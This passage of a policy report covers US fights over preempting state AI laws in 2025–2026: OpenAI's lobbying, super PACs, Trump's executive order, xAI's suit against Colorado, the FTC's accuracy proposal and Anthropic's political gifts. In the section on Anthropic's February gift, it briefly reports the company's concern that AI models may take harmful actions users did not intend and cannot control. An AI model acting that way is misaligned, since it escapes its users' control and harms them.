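OpenAI's part in setting up the network is better documented. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, was among those who advised on creating Leading the Future and its affiliates. OpenAI confirms that the network's founders consulted Lehane, but says he has no current role. Transformer also reported that some people who work on AI policy believe Lehane chose Vlasto to help lead the network. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, calls Leading the Future Lehane's "brainchild", which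 is more than the public evidence supports.

OpenAI's employees were among those who objected. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May 2026 to clarify the company's relationship with the network. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the June statement for staff on the day it came out, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Lovely also attributes Brockman's later decision about the second $25 million to employee pressure.

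Altman criticised AI companies' spending on the midterm campaigns in an interview with Politico in early October 2026. He thought it was clearly not working, according to a Russian translation of the interview, ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026). He did not expect political spending to make people like the technology more, and he wanted the industry to deal with the problems that worried them. He also distanced himself from Silicon Valley investors who were spending heavily to block strict rules, including through Leading the Future.

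Altman was talking about public opinion, and a super PAC can win races without changing it. Fairshake, for example, did not need voters to like crypto. But Brockman, the president of Altman's company, had supplied a third of Leading the Future's money, and Altman made the remark only days after Brockman's decision became public.

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI at first asked the states to defer to the federal government. In August 2025, the month Leading the Future launched, the company wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. It asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state law if the developer had a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the government, or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had already done both. Those agreements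 were voluntary, so a company could have met a legal duty in California through a voluntary commitment to the federal government or the EU.

By May 2026 Congress was deadlocked and Lehane had a different plan, which he called "reverse federalism". He told Politico that OpenAI wanted several big states to copy one another's AI safety laws and so "de facto create a national standard". In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, he argued that California, New York and Illinois would regulate AI anyway, and that OpenAI could only influence what kind of rules they chose. He focused much of his effort on governors, who can veto bills or insist on changes.

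Lehane took the idea from data privacy, where technology lobbyists had persuaded many states to pass nearly identical laws. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety group, made a similar complaint about OpenAI. He told Politico that the company had worked to weaken California's SB 53 and had helped weaken New York's RAISE Act by pressing Governor Hochul to bring it closer to California's law. Newsom's office denied that any one company had shaped his decisions.

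Illinois fits this pattern less well. OpenAI had supported a bill there that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees complained, it dropped that support and endorsed SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits. Calvin had expected the company to ask Illinois to leave the audits out. He called the endorsement a pleasant surprise and thought it might be a deliberate change of approach.

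The strategy leaves the states a fairly narrow role. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) described the essential parts of a state law as a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He warned that states which went further risked "policy creep", and he wanted federal experts to handle national security and highly technical reviews. In its policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) supported overriding state laws on frontier safety once "a comprehensive federal framework" addressed the same risks.

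This is close to Anthropic's stated position, since both companies would let Congress override state laws in exchange for federal rules. They disagree about how much risk those rules should tolerate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reported that Altman said the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits, though not a serious loss of control over AI. Altman also said that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed significantly on regulation.

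Leading the Future moved in the same direction as OpenAI. Build American AI endorsed the Illinois bill shortly after OpenAI did, but only once the legislature had passed it. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act even though it had spent millions of dollars opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who co-wrote the law. The American Innovators Network, another group that Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed both laws. Leading the Future's two main funders therefore wanted different things from the states, and the network was still supporting candidates who opposed strict rules.

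Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reconciles OpenAI's lobbying in the states with its requests for federal rules by arguing that in each case the company is trying to be the one "who holds the pen". This explains a good deal, including the letter to Newsom, but it does not explain the Illinois audits very well, because OpenAI accepted a duty there that it could probably have resisted.

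### Compliance costs

Supporters of a national standard point first to the number of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A company that sells AI software across the country has to find out which of those laws apply, change its product or paperwork to comply, and check again every year. Complying with all of them could take a lot of work even if each law is sensible.

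Much of this cost is the same whatever the size of the company, so it falls hardest on small ones. Suppose each state's rules cost $100,000 a year in lawyers and staff time (an invented figure) and ten states have them. The total of $1 million would be half the revenue of a start-up that earns $2 million a year, but 0.2% for a company that earns $500 million. OpenAI argued in its letter to Newsom that large firms can absorb such costs and "early-stage teams often cannot".

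The industry's best-known figure is an estimate of federal savings, not of these costs. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, because Wagener expects companies to adopt AI faster without state laws. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws slow adoption much less than Wagener assumes, most of the saving disappears.

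Better evidence would come from companies' records of what they spent on lawyers, staff and audits before and after a law took effect. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so the largest developers could by now publish such figures for California, and would have a reason to if the costs were high.

The frontier laws also have little effect on small firms. Most duties under the California and New York laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under either law.

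Colorado's original act is a much better example for the industry, because it could have imposed legal duties on a small employer for using hiring software it had bought. A federal bill that dealt only with frontier models would not have helped that employer. A bill that preempted state AI laws generally would have helped, but it would also have freed the largest developers from state frontier laws. The argument about small firms therefore supports relief for those firms, which Congress or the states could provide through exemptions.

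### How much the state laws overlap

The states that have acted on frontier AI have so far mostly copied one another, though fifty states could in theory write fifty incompatible laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a conservative think tank, says the laws of California, New York and Illinois all deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same priorities in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts and in international approaches.

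The laws still differ in places, but a company can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest one on each point. A developer that meets New York's deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's ordinary deadline, which is longer. A developer that hires an auditor to comply with Illinois law breaks no rule in New York. Complying with all three laws adds paperwork, and slight differences in definitions may cause real trouble for lawyers, but the total cost should be closer to the cost of the strictest law than to the sum of all three.

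Each of the three states also lets developers meet certain state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). If Congress passed incident-reporting rules as strict as the states', a company might need to file only one report even without preemption. These provisions would not help a company that wanted weaker rules.

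Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the think tank that published the report on the three laws, is less satisfied. He told Reason that the RAISE Act created "redundant and potentially contradictory requirements", such as five-year record-keeping and independent audits. The final act left out the audits, so that part of his objection no longer applies. Record-keeping may well be redundant, but keeping a document for five years does not contradict any duty to publish it.

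### Interstate commerce

A more serious objection is that when companies follow the strictest state's law everywhere, that state sets policy for the whole country. Rinehart expects any comprehensive AI law in California to become "the de facto national standard" because so many AI companies are based there and the market is so large. People in Texas or Ohio cannot vote for California's legislators. Congress is the only legislature that represents people in every state, and the Constitution gives it the power to regulate interstate commerce. Reverse federalism makes this problem worse because Lehane wants a few large states to set rules for the rest of the country.

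This is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but a weaker one for blocking state laws before it does, because a moratorium would not give Ohioans rules of their own choosing either. The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to strike down state laws merely because they affect other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states produce nearly all the pork that Californians eat.

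How much an out-of-state user loses also depends on what the law requires. SB 53 mainly makes developers publish safety frameworks they write themselves. A Texan who uses the same model benefits from that information and seldom gets a different product. A state that banned certain models or dictated their answers would impose far more on people in other states.

### Competition with China

Industry groups also argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help Chinese ones, as *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes. When Leading the Future launched, Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, warned that with the wrong policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", along with economic strength and national security. OpenAI told Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain if those laws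 slowed their American competitors. If the two countries are close in AI development, even a short delay could matter.

This justifies preemption only if state laws noticeably slow the leading developers, and the frontier laws probably do not. The largest companies published safety frameworks before California required it, and writing an incident report does not delay model training. Laws on hiring or lending may make ordinary businesses slower to adopt AI, which could hurt the economy somewhat, but they have little to do with who builds the most capable model.

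The same reasoning would count against a strict federal law. A demanding national standard could delay American developers more than several light state laws, and Chinese companies might ignore it just as easily. Competition with China is therefore mostly an argument for light rules, state or federal, and offers little support for a strong federal standard.

Lehane makes a different national security argument that is harder to answer. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon or break into critical systems may require classified information and specialists that no state has. Federal testing seems clearly better for this. But the federal government can test models without overriding state disclosure laws, and none of the three frontier laws requires the state itself to run such tests.

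### The missing federal rule

All of these arguments depend on a national standard existing. The 2025 moratorium did not include one, and by November 2026 Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI safety. Under the moratorium, California's frontier law would have been unenforceable for its first year, with nothing in its place.

A pause would also have prevented the states from experimenting. Illinois added independent audits to a model that California and New York had established, and within weeks of the bill's passage OpenAI was asking for independent audits in federal law too. Congress might have thought of requiring audits by itself, but the Illinois bill gave it an example to copy.

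Hashim and Irwin think preemption without an equivalent federal standard has become politically "untenable". OpenAI's June 2026 agenda had already made preemption conditional on a comprehensive federal framework. Lehane expects the state laws to lead to such a framework, but in the precedent he chose, states passed matching privacy laws and Congress never followed with a federal one.

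## The executive order of December 2025 and federal action against state laws

On 11 December 2025, nine days after House Republican leaders gave up on using the defence bill to preempt state AI laws, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal agencies tasks to carry out against "onerous" state AI laws until Congress passes a national standard. Trump complained that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some state laws force "ideological bias" into AI models, and that some regulate business outside the state.

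Trump singled out only one law, Colorado's AI Act. California arguably had more to lose, since it had enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

The order does not cancel any state law, and a clause that tried to would have had no effect, because the Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not a president's policy. Four days after the signing, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has opposed each of the administration's moves.

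The administration's best answer is that the order claims no such authority. A president can tell the Attorney General which laws to challenge in court. He can also tell agencies to use the powers Congress has given them, and a valid federal regulation overrides state law just as a statute does. The dispute is therefore about what powers each agency has.

| Provision | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
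|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Created 9 January; the department has joined a suit over Colorado's law |
| Commerce Department list of onerous state laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished in spring 2026, with no sign of it since |
| Broadband funding condition | 11 March 2026 | Cannot exclude any state until the Commerce list names its laws |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | The 90 days start only when Commerce publishes |
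| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed 1 July; not final |
| Recommendation for legislation | None | Published 20 March |

### The task force and xAI's suit against Colorado

The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force one day before the deadline. The Attorney General or a deputy chairs the task force, and its members come from offices such as the Solicitor General's and the Civil Division, according to the Justice Department's staff memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws. It can argue that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are otherwise unlawful.

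A private AI company, Elon Musk's xAI, sued first. On 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court in Denver to block Colorado's act before it took effect on 30 June, the date to which the legislature had postponed it. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI argued that Grok was a "high-risk" system under the act because employers use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers use it to process applications. The company would therefore have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and report known risks of it to the state.

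xAI's main claim was about free speech. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, but it exempted the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". According to xAI, a developer would have to change what its model says to fit the state's view of which discrimination is acceptable, and the First Amendment forbids a state to compel speech in this way. The company also argued that the act was too vague, that it denied people equal protection of the laws, and that it burdened interstate commerce.

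The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April. This appears to have been the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) cited the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection in objecting to both the exemption for diversity and the duty to prevent unintended differences between groups. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, said that such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

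Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60% of the men who apply and 40% of the women. The department's argument is strongest if the developer can close that gap only by scoring women more generously, because the state would be pushing a company to treat people differently by sex. But the developer might also find that the tool penalises career breaks, which have little to do with the job, and remove that criterion for everyone. The act required reasonable care, not equal results, so Colorado could have argued that it never forced anyone to discriminate. The exemption is harder to defend, although it permitted diversity programmes without requiring them.

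The equal protection argument against Colorado's act was separate from preemption, since a violation would have made the act invalid whatever federal AI policy was. A win for the department would also have had little effect on the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which address catastrophic risk and don't require developers to correct for differences between groups.

### Colorado rewrites its law

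The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to put the case on hold, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on 27 April. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 act before it took effect.

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the law drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments but keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping. Companies will have to tell people before using such a tool, explain adverse outcomes and arrange for meaningful human review. The maximum penalty is still $20,000 per violation. EPIC complained that the legislature had removed "many important safety and testing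 requirements".

Colorado's own leaders had wanted to change the act for two years, so this retreat can't be credited to the federal government alone. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the act in 2024, and in August 2025 Weiser called it "really problematic", which xAI quoted against him in its complaint. The suit may still have sped up the change. When xAI filed it, nobody had introduced a bill to amend the act that session, and Polis signed one five weeks later.

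The case continued after the rewrite. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), the pause also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act during the same session. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law during the case. Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

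The pause could last beyond 1 January 2027, when the new law takes effect. As a hypothetical example, if Colorado adopted its rules on 15 December, xAI's motion would be due on 12 January. If the court then ruled on 1 March, companies would be safe from enforcement for anything they did up to 15 March, even if xAI lost. The order does not limit this protection to xAI, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) described the whole law as paused.

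Colorado was still revising the rules in the autumn. In a letter for a hearing on 26 October, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complained that companies would see the final version only shortly before they had to comply. Weiser's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber wanted at least twelve months' notice because such a promise does not bind the state.

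xAI may have little left to argue. The National Law Review (2026) concluded that the rewrite makes many of the company's claims moot, because the duties about algorithmic discrimination are gone. xAI could still claim that the new notices compel speech, but a notice that a company used software to assess a loan application is a long way from a rule about what Grok may say.

### Interstate commerce

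Trump's order listed interstate commerce first among the task force's grounds for suing, but the Justice Department did not raise it in its Colorado complaint, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). xAI did make the argument, which rests on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law.

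xAI made two versions of the argument. It said first that Colorado was directly regulating conduct in other states. The 2024 act protected any Colorado resident, wherever the person was and wherever the developer had built or used the system, and xAI has no offices in Colorado. A Colorado student who applied for a job in Texas might thus bring the act into a Texan employer's hiring. The act reached only companies that did business in Colorado, though, and states routinely make outside companies answer for harm to their residents. In the 2023 case about Californian pork, the Supreme Court also rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it controls commerce elsewhere.

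The other version relies on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that a law that treats local and outside companies alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. This is the government's better argument, at least against a law that makes a company redesign a product for the whole country. It is much weaker against a disclosure law like California's SB 53, because the largest developers were already publishing most of what California requires. A challenger would need evidence of real costs that clearly outweigh the value of knowing how a company handles catastrophic risks.

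The frontier laws may be more exposed to a First Amendment challenge. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel developers "to disclose or report information", and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require disclosure. Courts tend to accept rules that make companies state plain facts about their products, and are more suspicious of rules that make them give opinions on contested subjects. Requiring incident reports seems safe under that distinction, but requiring published assessments of catastrophic risk is a closer case because they involve a good deal of judgment.

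The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over California's or New York's frontier AI laws. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would get a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

Another private lawsuit, over Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, has already produced rulings. The ban covers tools that turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images, and it carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted too much speech. Ellison replied that xAI had no standing to sue and that the law was constitutional.

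On 31 July the court denied a temporary restraining order because xAI had asked for one only three days before the ban was to start. On 4 September a federal judge also refused a preliminary injunction. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), he relied mainly on the company's delay of almost three months after the law passed, and also found no irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he said "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. xAI appealed the same day. The judge did not discuss whether the company was likely to win on free speech, so the ruling gives other states little guidance except that challengers should not wait.

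### The Commerce list, broadband money and the FCC

Much of the order depends on a Commerce Department list of state laws that conflict with federal policy, including any that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs". The department was supposed to compile the list and refer some of the laws to the task force. Jenner & Block noted in the spring of 2026 that the department had not yet published anything, which left companies and states guessing which laws were next.

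States on the list would lose access to part of their money from BEAD, the federal broadband programme. Having seen the Senate fail in its attempt to use the same money, Trump limited his condition to "non-deployment funds", which are what remains of a state's share after it has paid to build its networks. A rural state could therefore keep its AI laws and still get the money to build its networks. Trump also told every other federal agency to consider attaching a similar condition to its discretionary grants. A state with a conflicting AI law could then qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce that law while it received the money.

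It is doubtful that an agency can add such a condition afterwards. The Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981) that Congress must state the conditions on its grants clearly, so that states know what they are accepting. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court said that a condition should relate to the purpose of the money, and it let Congress withhold some highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Both cases involved conditions that Congress wrote. When Congress created BEAD in 2021 to extend internet access, it attached no condition about AI.

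The government can make a reasonable case. The leftover money is not yet committed, Congress gave the Commerce Department some say over how states use it, and a state that refuses the condition loses none of its network construction. Trump also told the department to explain how conflicting AI laws threaten the networks that BEAD pays for, which looks like an attempt to satisfy the *Dole* requirement. But that connection is weak, because although people need fast internet to use AI, a California rule about incident reports does not make it harder to lay cable there.

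Five months before the order, the Senate voted to drop a similar broadband condition, which is also awkward for the administration. Courts are wary of reading much into failed proposals, since legislators vote them down for many reasons, but here the administration would be claiming that a 2021 statute already allowed what its allies tried to get Congress to authorise in 2025.

The condition on future discretionary grants is safer because a state would know the terms before it applied, and some grant statutes give agencies wide discretion. The government would still need to show that each statute grants that discretion.

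The order's instructions to the FCC, which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, could matter most to Anthropic and other frontier developers. Once the Commerce list is out, the FCC chairman has 90 days to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set almost exactly this kind of standard. But the order does not require the FCC to adopt one, and the agency may well lack the power to do so. Its authority comes from statutes about communication by wire and radio, and an AI model is not obviously either. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the agency could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality rules in an area where it had given up its own power to regulate. The agency would have a still harder time with AI developers,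 because Congress has never clearly put them under its control.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC's contribution came almost four months late. On 1 July 2026 its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about what they called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The argument goes as follows:

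1. People who use an AI system generally expect it to give accurate answers, or at least to pursue the goals they have set for it.
2. A company that secretly steers the answers towards some other goal therefore deceives them, which breaks federal law.
3. The deception is the same if the hidden goal is to comply with a state law, such as a ban on discrimination.
4. A state law that requires hidden steering thus conflicts with federal law, and is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts", in the words of the FTC (2026).

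The second step goes further than the FTC usually does. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that deception cases have typically been about false claims for a product, whereas here the commission would apply the law to how a company designs its model. The third step turns a consumer protection policy into one about the states. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) reads it as covering compliance with state laws in general, so it could reach well beyond Colorado.

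The argument's weakest point is the word "hidden". The FTC accepts that a company can change what users expect through a truthful disclosure, as long as it is prominent enough to outweigh any contrary impression from the company's marketing, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026). Suppose a state requires a lender's AI tool to be adjusted so that it does not reject one ethnic group more often without good reason. The developer could make the adjustment and disclose it on the first screen, which would satisfy the state without deceiving anyone. Complying with both the state law and the federal ban on deception would be impossible only if the state required the adjustment and also forbade the company to mention it.

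The FTC could instead argue that such a state law obstructs the purposes of Congress, which is the other kind of conflict preemption. But Congress wrote Section 5 to stop companies from misleading people, and it did not give the commission a general power to decide which answers are accurate.

EPIC (2026) told the FTC much the same in comments on 31 July. It argued that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a consumer protection law, and that the commission has no authority to preempt state law in any case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined a comment that also argued that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by becoming an "arbiter" of which AI outputs are accurate enough (EFF, 2026). EFF also feared that the vague wording would make it easy for officials to pressure developers informally. xAI and the Justice Department made a similar accusation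 against Colorado, saying that it imposed an official version of the truth on AI models.

Past decisions mostly support EPIC's position on the FTC's authority. In *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), a federal appeals court struck down a commission rule against state restrictions on opticians' businesses, because a state acting as a lawmaker is not one of the "persons" the FTC may police. The FTC can reply that it would be policing companies, and that preemption would follow automatically from a conflict between federal and state law. That is its best argument, but a court would have to find a real conflict and would owe the commission's opinion little deference. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the federal drug regulator's claim that its labelling rules overrode state lawsuits.

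A policy statement also has less legal force than the drug regulator's rules did. It announces how an agency intends to use its powers but does not bind courts or states. It could still affect companies, because the FTC might sue one for secretly adjusting a model. A cautious developer would probably disclose more about its adjustments, or ask the state for leniency, long before any judge ruled on preemption.

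The proposal's main example was also out of date. Colorado had repealed the 2024 act's rules on algorithmic discrimination seven weeks earlier, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) instead describes the target as the revised law. If so, the FTC has a harder case, because a law that mainly requires notices, explanations and human review does not obviously make anyone change a model's answers. The FTC faces the same difficulty with the frontier laws. By late November the commission had not adopted a final version of the proposal.

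### The call for legislation and the Utah bill

Under the order's last substantial provision, two White House advisers were to draft a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The recommendation had to leave three subjects to the states: child safety, data centres and other computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and state governments' purchase and use of AI. The White House published its framework in March 2026.

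These exceptions apply only to the recommendation. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a state child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. The exceptions gave little protection in practice, as a bill in Utah soon showed.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House and a former sales manager at Google, introduced HB 286 for the 2026 session. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill used much the same thresholds as California's SB 53. It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Those running a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach would also have had to publish a child protection plan. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

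A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February, the day Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, the White House wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "an unfixable bill". This ruled out a compromise that kept the child protection plan and dropped the rest. The bill then died in the state senate.

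The letter had no legal force, so Utah's senators could have ignored it, and they may have had their own doubts about the bill. But opposition from a Republican White House carries serious weight in a Republican-controlled legislature. The administration got what it wanted on HB 286 within weeks, without having to argue that federal law preempted the bill. This kind of pressure works less well on Democrats. New York and Illinois both enacted their frontier AI laws after Trump's order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that by June, states were regulating AI more than they had before the order.

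After defying the White House, Fiefia challenged Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, in the Republican primary on 23 June and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. One state primary is poor evidence of what Republican voters think about AI, since the candidates differed on more than one bill and many voters had probably never heard of HB 286. But the result suggests that a Republican in a conservative state can defy the administration on AI and keep a political career. Fiefia is now a senator-elect and will join the state Senate, where his bill died, in January.

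## Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, February and July 2026

Public First began while House Republican leaders were trying to put preemption into the defence bill. In late November 2025, two former members of Congress, Utah Republican Chris Stewart and Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson, announced a nonprofit and two super PACs, one for each party. They wanted to counter a $100 million technology industry campaign against basic AI rules, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Bipartisan Super PAC Network Aims to Put the Brakes on AI*. Their own goal was $50 million, according to Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck*.

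The 2025 attempts at preemption helped them recruit. Carson told the Washington Examiner that the attempts had "mobilized people and groups across the country". The New York Times reported on 25 November that senior Anthropic employees were discussing how the company could spend money on politics, and that its executives would probably give to Carson's network. When the Examiner asked, neither Carson nor a spokesperson would promise to refuse the company's money.

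Stewart leads Defending Our Values, the Republican super PAC, and Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic one, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, an online tally of FEC filings. The third super PAC, Public First, helps fund the other two. In the first quarter of 2026 it sent $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values, Axios reported.

### The February announcement

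Anthropic gave several reasons for giving the first $20 million. Attackers already use AI to automate cyberattacks, and AI may later help people make dangerous weapons. Models may also take harmful actions that users did not intend and cannot control. To show how fast the technology was moving, the company said it had redesigned its difficult hiring test for software engineers several times because each new model beat the latest version.

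Anthropic also gave political reasons for the donation. In a recent poll, 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, but Anthropic saw "no federal framework on the horizon". It complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. It did not name Leading the Future, which had by then announced $125 million.

Public First Action would work with politicians of any party who shared four priorities:

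- rules that make frontier developers show the public how they manage risks
- a "robust" federal framework for AI, and no preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards"
- export controls on AI chips, to keep the United States ahead of authoritarian rivals
- targeted regulation of the most immediate serious dangers, namely biological weapons and cyberattacks made with AI's help

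Anthropic wanted a federal law and was willing to let it override state ones. It objected to Congress taking away the states' powers and putting little or nothing in their place, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Governors such as Ron DeSantis, who wanted to keep their own AI laws, were therefore allies against the moratorium but might not be allies once Congress was considering a serious federal bill.

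The February wording did not specify what the federal safeguards had to be stronger than, though the natural reading is the state laws they replaced. At the time, a federal law slightly stricter than California's SB 53 might have been enough, because New York had not finished amending its RAISE Act and Illinois had not passed its law. In June Anthropic adopted a much more demanding test.

### The restriction on election spending

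The press mostly reported the gift as election money. Bloomberg Law's headline was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* reported the gift alongside the super PACs' plans to back candidates. A CNBC report, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*, added that Public First Action planned to support 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. The group also launched ads that day for two Republican senators, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium.

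Anthropic had written only that the group would "support public education about AI", promote safeguards and keep America ahead in AI. Anthropic did not say whether the money could go to campaigns, and for two months neither it nor the group corrected the reports.

The restriction became public in mid-April 2026, when a spokesperson told Transformer that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". The company said so only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. By then the affiliated super PACs had spent heavily in House primaries in Texas and North Carolina.

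The ban applied to Anthropic because the Defense Department had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on political money, told the Washington Examiner that a contractor would break the law if it gave money to a nonprofit and earmarked it for a super PAC. He added that the FEC usually ignores such cases. The ban does not cover contractors' employees. Transformer reported that Perplexity, another contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a separate entity called Perplex AI.

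Anthropic probably attached the restriction when it made the gift, because a company with a large federal contract had an obvious legal reason to do so. But the only public evidence is Anthropic's own statement in April, two months later. In that statement, the restriction covered federal elections. In July, Anthropic said both gifts were also barred from state and local races. Either the April statement left out part of the original terms or the two sides tightened them afterwards.

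In February, Carson told the New York Times that his group, Public First Action, had raised nearly $50 million. In April, Transformer asked whether this money belonged to the nonprofit or the super PACs, how much the groups had raised since, and what share of the money could go to elections. Public First Action's spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, did not answer any of these questions.

The silence probably helped the group. Transformer pointed out that Anthropic's apparent backing made Public First look like a match for Leading the Future, which may have attracted other donors and reassured politicians who wanted to support regulation. Politicians may behave differently if they know the $20 million can only pay for public education. Transformer concluded that the group might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger".

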